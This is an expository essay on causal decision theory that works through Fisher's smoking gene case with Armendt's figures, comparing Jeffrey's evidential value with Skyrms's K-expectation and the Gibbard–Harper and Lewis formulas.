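# Skyrms's causal decision theory and Fisher's smoking gene

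## The smoking gene case and the evidential calculation

The smoking gene case is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A person who enjoys cigarettes and dreads cancer is deciding whether to smoke. The person believes that smoking itself does no harm, and that smokers get lung cancer more often only because a certain gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop the disease. The person should smoke according to causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, but should refrain according to a simple form of evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how welcome the news of it would be.

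Fisher's smoking gene case is a good test of the version of causal decision theory that Brian Skyrms put forward in *Causal Necessity* (1980). The calculation is short, and agreement on the right answer is unusually wide. Schwarz (2021) reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that almost everyone thinks the advice to refrain from smoking is wrong.

### Fisher's hypothesis

Philosophers name the case after R. A. Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist who disputed the growing medical view that cigarettes cause lung cancer. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the *British Medical Journal*, Fisher (1957) gave two other explanations that the statistics had not ruled out. Early cancer, or the inflammation that precedes it, might lead people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might both be "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype".

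Fisher (1958) gave his reasons at more length the following year in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*. He explained that when A and B are associated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. An experimenter can rule out the last two possibilities at once only by assigning A at random, and nobody could choose a thousand teenagers by lot and force them to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher leaned towards a common cause, most obviously the genotype, but he offered the idea as something to investigate and said he was not claiming that any explanation had been proved.

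Fisher did have some evidence from twins. Among the German male pairs that Fisher (1958) described in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, 24 per cent of one-egg twins had distinctly different smoking habits, against 51 per cent of two-egg twins. A critic suggested that one-egg twins might copy each other more. Fisher (1958) replied in *Cancer and Smoking* with figures on female pairs. Smoking habits differed in 4 of the 27 one-egg pairs separated at birth and in 5 of the 26 brought up together. This is decent evidence that genes affect whether people smoke, but not that the same genes cause lung cancer, let alone often enough to account for the gap in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers. For that, Fisher relied on analogy, chiefly with inbred strains of mice, which differ in their rates of cancer.

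Later research went against Fisher's hypothesis. The statistics blog StatsChat (2013) mentions animal experiments, including the "smoking beagles" of Duke University, which showed that smoking can cause cancer. It also mentions studies of twins and of measured genotypes, which found genetic differences too small to explain the correlation. Smoking does cause lung cancer, so the smoking gene case simply stipulates Fisher's hypothesis, which he never claimed to have established. The question is what someone who believed it ought to do.

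### What the agent believes

*A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) tells the story in the first person. The smoker believes that a single genetic factor influences the dispositions to smoke and to contract cancer, and accounts for the statistical link between them. The smoker also believes that nobody can influence their own genes and that smoking is not harmful. Smoking this cigarette would bring a small pleasure, while cancer would be very bad. The smoker does not know whether they carry the gene.

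All of this describes the agent's state of mind. Someone who held these beliefs in the real world would be badly mistaken about tobacco but would face the same decision problem, because a theory of rational choice starts from what the agent thinks and wants.

The smoker must firmly believe that smoking is harmless. Fisher thought it perfectly rational for a smoker who could not assess the danger to give up cigarettes "as a kind of insurance". Such a smoker suspects that cigarettes may cause cancer, and a causal theorist can agree that this suspicion is a reason to stop. The same suspicion appears in an early version of the smoking choice in decision theory. In a May 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), Robert Stalnaker imagined a man who finds two explanations of the correlation equally likely, one genetic and one on which smoking causes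 cancer. Armendt's smoker has no such doubt, so any reason they have to refrain must come from the correlation alone.

Many later writers replace the gene with a lesion, often a brain lesion. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which Susan believes that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer. The lesion *screens off* smoking from cancer, meaning that the two are uncorrelated once we fix whether the lesion is present. If someone already knows whether Susan has the lesion, learning that she smokes gives them no further evidence about whether she will get cancer. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer.

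Statisticians call this structure confounding, and it is the same whether the common cause is a gene or a lesion. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws it as a diagram with arrows from the lesion to both smoking and cancer. The diagram also has an arrow from smoking to cancer, to keep the example general, but the usual story and Armendt's leave that arrow out.

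### Jeffrey's formula

Susan prefers smoking whether or not she will get cancer, which suggests a quick argument that she should smoke. But arguments of this form can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam, and so does not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. A sound decision rule must let the probabilities of the outcomes vary with the act.

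Richard Jeffrey provided such a rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Jeffrey wanted to handle cases where the state of the world is not independent of the act, without using causal notions. His rule uses three quantities. A *subjective probability* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants something to be true. The *conditional probability* of C given A, written P(C | A), is the probability of A and C together divided by the probability of A, which must not be zero. It measures how strongly the agent believes C on the supposition that A is true.

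Let A be an act and let the C's be its possible consequences, described so that exactly one of them will occur. Jeffrey's formula for the value of the act is then

V(A) = Σ P(C | A) × V(A & C)

where the sum runs over all the C's. For each consequence the agent multiplies the value of doing the act and getting that consequence by the probability of the consequence given the act, and then adds up the results. This total is the act's *evidential value*, V. For the student it works well. Passing is likelier given study than given idleness, so studying has the higher V as long as the effort is not too great.

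The probabilities in the formula measure evidence, and Armendt warns against reading them as estimates of what an act causes. He illustrates the difference with a coin that an agent knows to be biased two to one towards either heads or tails, with each bias equally likely. The agent's probability for heads, given a toss, is 1/2. This number reflects the agent's information, not the coin's real chance of heads, which the agent knows is either 2/3 or 1/3.

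### The calculation

Armendt, not Fisher or Skyrms, supplied these figures for the smoking gene case, in a note to his 1986 paper. Enjoying the cigarette is worth 2 utiles (units of utility) and contracting cancer is worth −1000. Not enjoying it and not contracting cancer are each worth 0. The values add, so enjoying the cigarette and contracting cancer are together worth −998. The smoker's degrees of belief and the products that go into the sum are as follows.

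| Outcome | Value | Probability given smoking | Product | Probability given refraining | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and cancer | −998 | .7 | −698.6 | .01 | −9.98 |
| Enjoyment, no cancer | 2 | .25 | 0.5 | .04 | 0.08 |
| Cancer, no enjoyment | −1000 | .04 | −40 | .25 | −250 |
| Neither | 0 | .01 | 0 | .7 | 0 |
| **V** | | | **−738.1** | | **−259.9** |

Armendt rounds the totals to −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining. Refraining has the higher V by about 478 utiles, so an agent who picks the act with the highest V will not smoke.

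Nearly all of that difference comes from cancer. Adding the two cancer rows gives a probability of cancer of .74 given smoking and .26 given refraining. Multiplying the gap of .48 by 1000 gives 480 utiles in favor of refraining. The probability of enjoyment is .95 given smoking and .05 given refraining, which gives 1.8 utiles in favor of smoking. (The .05 is a little odd, since a person who refrains has no cigarette to enjoy, but it contributes only a tenth of a utile.) With the same probabilities and the same pleasure, refraining would still have the higher expected utility if the utility of cancer were anything below −3.75.

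### Why causal theorists object

The table does not include the gene. The numbers .74 and .26 reflect the smoker's belief that the gene is the only link between cigarettes and cancer, but a smoker who thought that tobacco smoke damages the lungs could have the same numbers, and Jeffrey's formula would yield the same recommendation. The two smokers ought to reason differently. If smoke damages the lungs, refraining is a way of avoiding cancer. If the gene is responsible, the smoker already has it or lacks it, and refraining cannot change that.

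Refraining does change the smoker's evidence. On learning that they have refrained, they can be more confident that they lack the gene, and so more confident of staying healthy. Armendt, following a remark by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, complains that such an agent knowingly gives something up to produce evidence of a state they want, without helping to produce the state itself. In his example the agent gives up only a little, 1.8 utiles of expected pleasure, but gains nothing except good news. Stalnaker had made the same complaint in his letter to Lewis, writing that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act.

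Sjölander's statistical terms make the mistake easy to locate by separating two comparisons. The first compares the average outcomes of people who smoke with those of people who do not. The second compares how people would fare on average if they all smoked with how they would fare if none of them did. If the smoker's beliefs are correct, the first comparison shows a large difference in cancer rates and the second shows none. The causal theorist holds that only the second bears on the choice.

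The complaint counts against *naive evidentialism*, the practice of choosing the act with the highest V without first allowing for what the agent knows about their own beliefs and desires. Armendt says that he is discussing this unsophisticated form of the theory. The theory's defenders reply that a self-aware smoker would already have the bad news before lighting up, and so would smoke on evidential grounds too.

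The wider dispute between the two theories centers on Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure and which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Taking one box is therefore strong evidence that the million is there, although the player who takes both gets $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

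If the predictor is right nine times in ten, and money measures utility, Armendt's figures give a V of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Here, though, many people are content with the evidential answer. Neal notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem, but treats the causal answer to the lesion case as generally accepted. So an evidentialist can defend taking one box, but would find it much harder to defend telling the smoker to refrain. Skyrms reports that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey himself that the act with the highest V is not always the one to choose.

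Armendt shows that including the gene in the calculation doesn't change the value of smoking if the smoker averages the values with and without the gene, weighting them by the probabilities of having and lacking it *given the act*. The probability axioms guarantee that this sum equals the one that leaves the gene out, so smoking still comes out at −738. The problem is that these weights depend on the act, even though the act has no influence on the gene. Skyrms's rule replaces them with the unconditional probabilities.

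## Calculating the K-expectation of smoking

The smoker first needs a set of hypotheses to assign unconditional probabilities to. Skyrms says in *Causal Necessity* that the agent should consider the factors "outside our influence at the time of decision" that are causally relevant to the outcome (quoted in Gallow, *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*). A full specification of those factors is a K, and a set of K's of which exactly one must be true is a *K-partition*. In the smoking gene case, the gene is the only such factor, so there are two K's, one in which the smoker has the gene and one in which they don't.

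The agent then compares the acts as follows:

1. List the factors that the agent cannot influence and that make a causal difference to what the agent cares about.
2. Form the K-partition from the possible combinations of those factors.
3. Take one K at a time and work out the value of each act on the assumption that this K is true.
4. Multiply each of these values by the agent's unconditional probability for that K, and add up the results for each act.
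5. Choose the act with the highest total.

That total is the act's *K-expectation*, U:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K & A) × V(C & K & A)]

The outer sum runs over the K's and the inner sum over the consequences, the C's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the formula, a K must fully specify the factors that the agent cannot influence, whereas a C may be a partial description of those the agent can influence. The K's must be complete because the probabilities of the C's are still conditional on the act. If the K's omit a relevant factor that correlates with the act, those probabilities will reflect the correlation as if it were an effect of the act.

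### With the gene and without it

Armendt gives a second set of figures for the smoker, with separate probabilities for people with and without the gene. The values of the outcomes are the same as before.

| Outcome | Value | Gene, smoke | Gene, refrain | No gene, smoke | No gene, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and cancer | −998 | .8 | .045 | .15 | .005 |
| Enjoyment, no cancer | 2 | .15 | .005 | .8 | .045 |
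| Cancer, no enjoyment | −1000 | .045 | .8 | .005 | .15 |
| Neither | 0 | .005 | .15 | .045 | .8 |
| **Value of the act** | | **−843.1** | **−844.9** | **−153.1** | **−154.9** |

For a smoker with the gene, the sum is (.8 × −998) + (.15 × 2) + (.045 × −1000) = −843.1. The other columns work the same way. Smoking is better than refraining by 1.8 utiles, whether or not the person has the gene.

The margin is the same because the risk of cancer does not differ between the acts. With the gene, the probability of cancer is .845 whether the person smokes or refrains, and without the gene it is .155 either way, so the gene screens off smoking from cancer. The acts differ only in the pleasure of the cigarette. That pleasure is worth 1.8 utiles, as it was in the evidential calculation, where the 480 utiles in favor of refraining outweighed it.

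The last step is to weight the two cases. If p is the smoker's probability of having the gene, then

U(smoke) = −843.1p − 153.1(1 − p)

U(refrain) = −844.9p − 154.9(1 − p)

and smoking wins by 1.8 whatever p is. At p = .5 the totals are −498.1 and −499.9. A smoker who was more worried about the gene would have lower totals for both acts but would reach the same decision.

Smoking *dominates* refraining here, meaning it is the better act under every hypothesis in the partition. An agent with a dominant act can choose it without settling how likely the hypotheses are. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells states the principle of dominance on the condition that the choice of act does not causally affect which hypothesis is true. The student who decided not to study ignored that condition, but the smoker's case meets it because smoking does not change which genes a person has.

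Smoking dominates refraining here only in the sense that its consequences are better on average under each K. A person with the gene could still smoke and get cancer, or refrain and stay healthy, and the first outcome is much worse than the second.

### Where the two calculations part

Armendt chose the two sets of figures to be consistent, so we can work out how likely the gene must be given each act. Overall, the probability of cancer given smoking was .74. That number has to be a weighted average of .845 and .155, which makes the probability of the gene given smoking about .85. The same reasoning from the .26 for refraining gives about .15. (The more exact figures, .848 and .152, reproduce the probabilities of the four separate outcomes to within about .001.)

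If we put these weights into the calculation in place of p, smoking gets .848 × −843.1 plus .152 × −153.1, or about −738, and refraining gets .152 × −844.9 plus .848 × −154.9, or about −260. These are the evidential values again. Only the weights have changed, not the values under each K. Skyrms's rule uses the same odds of having the gene for both acts, whereas the naive evidentialist uses a typical smoker's odds for smoking and a typical refrainer's odds for refraining, and so compares the acts as if two different people were doing them.

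In his 1990 paper, Skyrms writes the relation between U and V as V(A) = U(A | A). An act's evidential value is the K-expectation it would have if the agent first updated on the news of doing it. U and V therefore agree whenever the act is no evidence about the K's. Most everyday choices are like this, and Jeffrey's formula works well for them.

The probability of having the gene, p, still depends on how likely the smoker thinks they are to smoke. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to smoke or refrain should put p at .5, while someone 90 per cent sure of smoking should put it at about .78. For the second person, the K-expectation of smoking is −690.1 and that of refraining is −691.9. Both values fall as the person becomes surer that they will smoke, but smoking still has the higher one.

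### When the partition is wrong

The formula gives the right answer only if it uses the right K's. Armendt does not run the checks that follow, but his figures are enough to run them.

Suppose that the smoker ignores the gene and uses a partition with a single member, "things are as they are", which is certain to be true. The outer sum then has one term with a weight of 1, and the formula reduces to Jeffrey's, which favors refraining. So Skyrms's theory is causal because it requires the K's to include every causally relevant factor outside the agent's influence, not because of the form of its formula.

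The opposite mistake is to include in the K's something that the agent can influence. Suppose the other smoker, who has the same overall probabilities but thinks that smoke damages the lungs and so ought to refrain, uses "I will get cancer" and "I will not get cancer" as the K's. Given cancer, smoking is worth −998.1 and refraining −999.9. Given no cancer, smoking is worth 1.9 and refraining 0.1. Smoking appears to dominate, by about 1.8 utiles in each case, so the smoker lights up. This is the same mistake the student made about the exam. The calculation treats cancer as already settled, so it leaves out the main effect this smoker thinks smoking has, which is to make cancer more likely.

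An agent does not have to list every fact about the world, although the official definition of a K seems to require it. Gallow proves that a finer partition makes no difference under certain conditions. In both the coarse and the fine partition, each K together with an act must fix the objective chances of the outcomes, and the agent's conditional probabilities must match those chances. If the gene and the act together fix the smoker's chance of cancer, dividing each K further by eye color would add terms to the sum without changing the totals.

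### Doubts about the gene

So far the smoker has been certain that cigarettes are harmless. Armendt notes that Skyrms's theory can also handle agents who are unsure of the causal story, citing Skyrms's own discussion of such cases. The agent includes the rival stories in the partition, because which one is true is another causally relevant fact that the agent cannot influence. Each story has its own list of relevant factors, and each K combines a story with those factors. Armendt imagines a smoker who wonders whether smoking causes cancer after all, or whether aliens are running cancer experiments on smokers from afar.

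Leave out the aliens, and let q be the smoker's probability that cigarettes cause cancer. To have definite numbers, suppose that on this hypothesis the gene is irrelevant and smoking raises the probability of cancer from .2 to .7. There are now three K's:

- smoking is harmless and the smoker has the gene;
- smoking is harmless and the smoker lacks the gene;
- smoking causes cancer.

Under each of the harmless hypotheses, smoking is still better by 1.8 utiles. Under the harmful one it brings the same extra pleasure but costs .5 × 1000 = 500 utiles in added risk, so it is worse by 498.2. Overall, smoking is ahead by

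1.8(1 − q) − 498.2q = 1.8 − 500q

which is positive only if q is below .0036. A smoker who saw even one chance in 250 that cigarettes do this much damage should put the packet away. Stalnaker's man, who found the genetic and the causal explanations equally likely, would be about 248 utiles better off refraining if he had these values.

The advice to smoke therefore holds only for someone almost completely convinced of Fisher's hypothesis, because the pleasure of smoking is small and the harm it would cause if the hypothesis were false is very large.

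### Eells's objection and Armendt's theorem

Eells doubted that agents could be expected to find the right partition. As Armendt reports the objection, anyone using Skyrms's theory needs a general way to choose the K's, and so must understand what it means for a state to be outside their influence and causally relevant to an outcome. Eells thought this was too subtle to demand, even in a theory of how people *should* decide. He also complained that Skyrms's theory had no representation theorem and so, unlike Jeffrey's, no guarantee that it applies broadly.

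A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there are a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Eells explains how preferences can reveal probabilities. If someone wants a prize and would rather receive it if it rains than if it snows, they must think rain more likely than snow. Some of the axioms are necessary for any such representation to exist, such as the requirement that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Others are technical and require the set of options to be rich enough.

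Such a theorem shows that the numbers in a decision rule correspond to something in the agent, and it gives the conditions that the agent's preferences must meet for the rule to fit them, but it cannot prove that the rule is correct.

Armendt supplied a theorem for Skyrms's theory by adapting a result that Peter Fishburn published in 1973. The main addition to Jeffrey's theory is *conditional preference*, a preference for one thing on the supposition that another is true, which differs from a preference for both things together. For example, supposing that I am in hospital with a serious illness, I very much want to have medical insurance, but supposing that I have insurance, I still do not want to be in hospital, even though I would be insured and in hospital in both cases.

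With Armendt's figures, smoking is worth −498.1 to a smoker who gives the gene a probability of .5. If they suppose that they will smoke, the gene becomes more likely and the value of smoking falls to −738.1. If they suppose that they will refrain, it rises to −258.1. But if they suppose that they have the gene, smoking is worth −843.1, and also supposing that they will smoke doesn't change that value.

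Armendt turns this into a test for K's. If K belongs to a suitable partition, an agent who supposes that K is true should want to do A just as much after also supposing that they will do A. The partition into having and lacking the gene passes this test. The partition with a single member fails, because without any supposition about the gene, the value of smoking drops from −498.1 to −738.1 when the smoker supposes that they will smoke.

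From here it is a short way to Skyrms's formula. Write U(A, K) for the value of A on the supposition that K is true. The theorem yields

U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A, K)

and so the unconditional weights are already in place. If the K's pass the test, the agent can replace U(A, K) with the value of A on the supposition that both A and K are true. That value is an average over the consequences, with weights P(C | K & A). Provided that the C's describe the consequences in enough detail to capture everything the agent values about the act, the result is the K-expectation.

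In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), Armendt describes the objection about partitions as a worry that decision theory would have to depend on an adequate theory of causal independence and relevance. His reply answers that version of the objection. An agent can apply the test without a definition of causation, because the test involves only preferences and suppositions. The agent also doesn't need to be right about the causal facts, since a partition has to fit the agent's own beliefs.

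Even with the test, the agent has to make causal judgments. The person who thinks that smoke damages the lungs is tempted to use "cancer" and "no cancer" as the K's, but the test rules this partition out. On the supposition that they will smoke and stay healthy, smoking is worth about 2 utiles. On the supposition that they will refrain and stay healthy, smoking looks terrible, because it could well have given them the cancer that they are going to avoid. But they rank smoking so low on the second supposition only because they already believe that it causes cancer. Someone with no idea whether smoke is harmful would be just as unsure about the conditional preference as about the choice of K's. Armendt more or less accepts this when he says that selecting a partition is an empirical task and that the agent's preferences reflect their causal beliefs.

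Evidentialists may face the same burden. Skyrms (1990) points out that to apply Jeffrey's theory, one must first identify the propositions that the agent can make true at will, which already takes causal judgment. That is a fair point, although knowing that I can light a cigarette is much easier than knowing what causes cancer. Hitchcock (1996), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, observes that probabilistic theories of causation also need a carefully chosen partition to remove spurious correlations, and explores whether decision theory might come first and help explain causation. More recently, Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, showed how to identify a person's causal judgments from their preferences over interventions, given suitable axioms. That supports Armendt's idea that preferences can carry causal information,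 but it again requires the person to have causal judgments already.

Armendt's answer to the complaint about the missing theorem is more complete. His theorem fixes the agent's probabilities uniquely, and fixes the utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Eells himself says that Jeffrey's theorem leaves some freedom in both. But Armendt's theorem requires the agent to have preferences about a huge range of lotteries whose prizes are pieces of news, such as a lottery between the news that it will rain tomorrow and the news that it will not. Armendt admits that no real person has preferences so rich or so finely graded, and he reads the axioms as describing a larger structure into which a rational person's preferences should fit. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) also grants that Jeffrey's foundation has the advantage of not needing these lotteries.

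The same paper shows that Jeffrey's theorem is less of an advantage for the evidentialist than it seems. One of its axioms, Impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. The test compares them by combining each with a third proposition, and the axiom requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition one uses. Armendt constructs a case in which a player who prefers to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem violates this axiom, and he explains how to build a similar case for the smoking gene. If he is right, Jeffrey's theorem applies to a person's preferences for news, but not to the preferences of someone who would smoke for Skyrms's reasons. Causal theorists have since gained a more general foundation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Joyce proved a theorem in 1999 that yields either causal or evidential decision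 theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

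## The same choice under Gibbard and Harper's and Lewis's formulas

Skyrms puts the agent's causal beliefs into the K's. Other causal theorists put them into conditionals about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. The answer is a *counterfactual*, a conditional of the form "if I were to do A, C would happen", which philosophers write as A □→ C. Stalnaker's letter to Lewis had proposed using the probabilities of such conditionals where Jeffrey uses conditional probabilities. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal into a theory, in which the value of an act is

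U(A) = Σ P(A □→ C) × V(A & C)

The two kinds of probability differ for the smoker. Smoking is evidence of the gene, but when the smoker asks what would happen if they smoked, they hold their genes fixed and change only the act and whatever it influences.

### What would happen if I smoked

Gibbard and Harper assume that for each act there is a fact about which outcome would result. On this assumption, a carrier of the gene who smokes will get cancer exactly when "if I smoked, I would get cancer" is true of them, so by Armendt's figures this conditional has a probability of .845 among carriers who smoke. If whether a carrier smokes gives no evidence about whether the conditional is true, it has the same probability among carriers who refrain. For people without the gene the probability is .155, and a smoker who puts the probability of having the gene at one half should average the two, which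 gives .5. The same steps give .5 for "if I refrained, I would get cancer".

| Outcome | Value | Probability that smoking would lead to it | Product | Probability that refraining would lead to it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and cancer | −998 | .475 | −474.05 | .025 | −24.95 |
| Enjoyment, no cancer | 2 | .475 | 0.95 | .025 | 0.05 |
| Cancer, no enjoyment | −1000 | .025 | −25 | .475 | −475 |
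| Neither | 0 | .025 | 0 | .475 | 0 |
| **U** | | | **−498.1** | | **−499.9** |

These are the K-expectations again, and smoking wins by 1.8 utiles.

Armendt instead says that the agent should give a very low degree of belief to "I smoke → I get cancer", because smoking does not cause the gene and the gene is the only link between smoking and cancer. But the conditional is also true of someone who would get cancer whether or not they smoked, and even someone certain that they lack the gene should give it a probability of .155. "Very low" is right only if the conditional means that smoking would cause the cancer, which is not the meaning that Gibbard and Harper's formula requires.

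The formula also depends on reading the conditionals causally. Gallow points out that many people can read a sentence about what would have happened in Newcomb's problem in two ways. Someone who took both boxes can think "if I had taken one, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be rich", or "if I had taken one, the opaque box would still have been empty". Only the second is a *causal counterfactual*, which holds fixed whatever the act does not influence. The smoker's conditionals are ambiguous in the same way. If the smoker accepts "if I refrained, that would be because I lacked the gene", the formula can end up using the .74 and .26 from the evidential calculation.

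Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, makes this point against Gibbard and Harper. On their definition, a state is causally independent of a choice between two acts when it would hold given one act if and only if it would hold given the other. Dorst imagines someone who can visit the zoo only today. If they go, it was true a year ago that they were one year away from going, and if they stay home, it was not. The definition therefore makes a fact about last year depend causally on today's choice, which is absurd. He also argues that if a predictor is right in all the nearby possible worlds, "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true, so the formula favors taking one box. Causal theorists can fairly reply that they never intended this reading. But then the word "if" does not pick out the right conditionals by itself, and the agent needs a causal judgment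 to choose the reading, just as they do to choose Skyrms's K's.

### A bet with no outcome that would result

The assumption that there is always a fact about what would happen may fail for a coin toss. If nobody tosses a certain coin, it may be false that it would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. Gallow gives an example in which someone offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If you accept, you lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false, and you should give each a probability of 0. The formula then multiplies both losses by 0 and values the bet at 0, the same as declining it, so it permits you to accept.

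The smoker could run into the same problem. If the gene gives its carriers only a chance of cancer, and enjoying the cigarette is also a matter of chance, there may be no fact about which of the four outcomes would follow from smoking or from refraining. In that case both acts would score 0, and the formula would rank them equally.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis rejected the assumption and built his theory to do without it. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis suggested that causal decision theorists "share one common idea" and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. His own formula is

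U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Here each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a proposition that fully specifies whether and how the present choice would affect each thing the agent cares about. V is still Jeffrey's evidential value, but the agent calculates it within each K, where the causal relations are already settled.

As Gallow explains, Lewis expressed these hypotheses as counterfactuals about chances. Each K contains one conditional for every available act, stating what the chances of the relevant outcomes would be if the agent chose that act. For the smoker there are two:

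- if I smoked, my chance of cancer would be .845, and if I refrained, it would also be .845;
- if I smoked, my chance of cancer would be .155, and if I refrained, it would also be .155.

A complete version would add the chances of enjoyment (.95 with the cigarette and .05 without it) and the chances of each combination. The smoker believes the first hypothesis is true if they have the gene and the second if they do not. The acts therefore have the same values under these hypotheses as they had with and without the gene, so the totals do not change.

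The coin now causes no difficulty. Even if there is no fact about how it would land, there is a fact about its chances, which would be one half each for heads and tails. Under Lewis's formula, the bet is worth −$99.50, so you should decline it.

### How Skyrms analysed counterfactuals

According to Gallow, Skyrms thought counterfactual conditionals were ambiguous and hoped to "avoid unanalyzed counterfactual machinery as much as possible". He started instead from the factors outside the agent's influence and used them to explain what the conditionals mean.

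On his analysis, "if I were to do A, the chance of C would be x" is true exactly when A and the factors outside the agent's influence together determine that the chance of C is x. The probability of "if I were to do A, C would happen" is the agent's expectation of that chance. For each K, the smoker multiplies the chance of cancer if they smoke by the unconditional probability of that K, then adds the results to get (.5 × .845) + (.5 × .155) = .5.

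Gibbard and Harper's formula requires this number, but Skyrms reaches it without assuming there is a fact about whether the smoker would get cancer. The same method gives each possible result of the coin bet a probability of one half, so the bet is now worth −$99.50 even under the simpler formula. So Skyrms could accept both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's, as long as the conditionals in them had the meaning he gave them. Gallow concludes that Skyrms and Lewis disagreed about what to define and what to take as basic, not about whether counterfactuals matter to rational choice.

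Elga's *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist* offers a way to compare the theories by how an agent adjusts their probabilities when supposing an act. Jeffrey's agent conditionalizes on smoking and arrives at .74 for cancer. Gibbard and Harper's agent uses the probability of the counterfactual "if I smoked, I would get cancer." An agent with a K-partition conditionalizes on smoking within each K but leaves the probabilities of the K's unchanged. With the figures above, the last two agents both arrive at .5.

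### When the totals agree

Gibbard and Harper's total equals Lewis's if there is always a fact about what would happen if the agent did each act, and the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about. Each dependency hypothesis is then a list of what each act would lead to. The probability that smoking would lead to cancer is the sum of the probabilities of the lists on which it does, so the two formulas add up the same quantities in a different order.

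Lewis's total and Skyrms's are the same if one partition refines the other and both meet Gallow's conditions on chances, under which dividing the K's by eye color made no difference. One partition refines another if it only divides the other's members into smaller ones.

To see why this is enough, suppose that the gene comes in two variants with identical effects, and that the smoker gives one a probability of .3 and the other .2. Skyrms's partition might list the variants separately, while Lewis's has a single hypothesis on which the chance of cancer is .845 with or without smoking. That hypothesis is true of a person with either variant, so the chances given smoking are the same for both, and smoking is worth −843.1 in each case. Skyrms's formula adds .3 × −843.1 to .2 × −843.1, which equals Lewis's single term, .5 × −843.1. Gallow's proof generalizes this reasoning, since smaller members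 have the same chances as the larger member that contains them, and their probabilities add up to its probability.

An agent's probabilities need not match the chances if the agent has information about the future that goes beyond the chances. A smoker who trusted a fortune-teller's report that they would get cancer should not set their probability at .845 just because that was the chance.

Armendt reports that Lewis objected to Skyrms's description of the K's except under a broad interpretation that makes them equivalent to Lewis's own dependency hypotheses. If "factors outside our influence" covered only particular facts such as having the gene, then for a smoker who doubts Fisher's hypothesis, a K would leave open whether cigarettes cause cancer, and so would not fix the chance of cancer given smoking. The factors must also include how cancer depends on smoking, which is outside the smoker's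 influence too. Skyrms let agents put rival causal stories into the partition, so his practice fits the broad interpretation.

### When there is no fact about the chances

Lewis's theory assumes that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. James Joyce doubts this, and Gallow quotes his example: if you had one more child than you ever will, what would be the chance that she grew up to be a dentist? Joyce thinks the question has no answer, because nothing in the actual facts makes one figure reasonable. Lewis also had misgivings about the assumption, but proposed to deal with the problem only if it arose.

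Joyce and Howard Sobel used a more general method, *imaging*. The agent considers each way the world might be and asks what it would be like if they did A. The answer can be a single possible world in which they do A, or a spread of probability over several. The agent weights each answer by the probability of the world they started from, adds up the results to get a new probability function, Pᴬ, and uses it to value the act:

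U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

where the W's are complete possible worlds. If there are facts about what the chances would be, and the spread matches them, this total equals Lewis's. If there are no such facts, Joyce sets only limits. The probability of C must be at least the agent's expectation of the chance that C would have, and at most one minus the expectation for not-C.

Suppose that the smoker gives a probability of .1 to there being no fact about their chance of cancer, and divides the rest equally between the two hypotheses above. The expected chance of cancer is then .45, and so is the expected chance of no cancer, so the probability of cancer can be anywhere from .45 to .55. The difference between the ends of that range is worth 100 utiles, far more than the pleasure of a cigarette. But a smoker who is sure that cigarettes are harmless must use the same probability of cancer for smoking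 and for not smoking, and smoking still has the higher expected utility, by 1.8 utiles.

### Hedden's case for a different name

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that a theory based on what would happen if an act were performed is different from, and better than, causal decision theory "properly so called". Hedden prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula and argues mainly against Lewis and Skyrms. Gallow replies to three kinds of case in which Hedden thinks causation and counterfactuals diverge.

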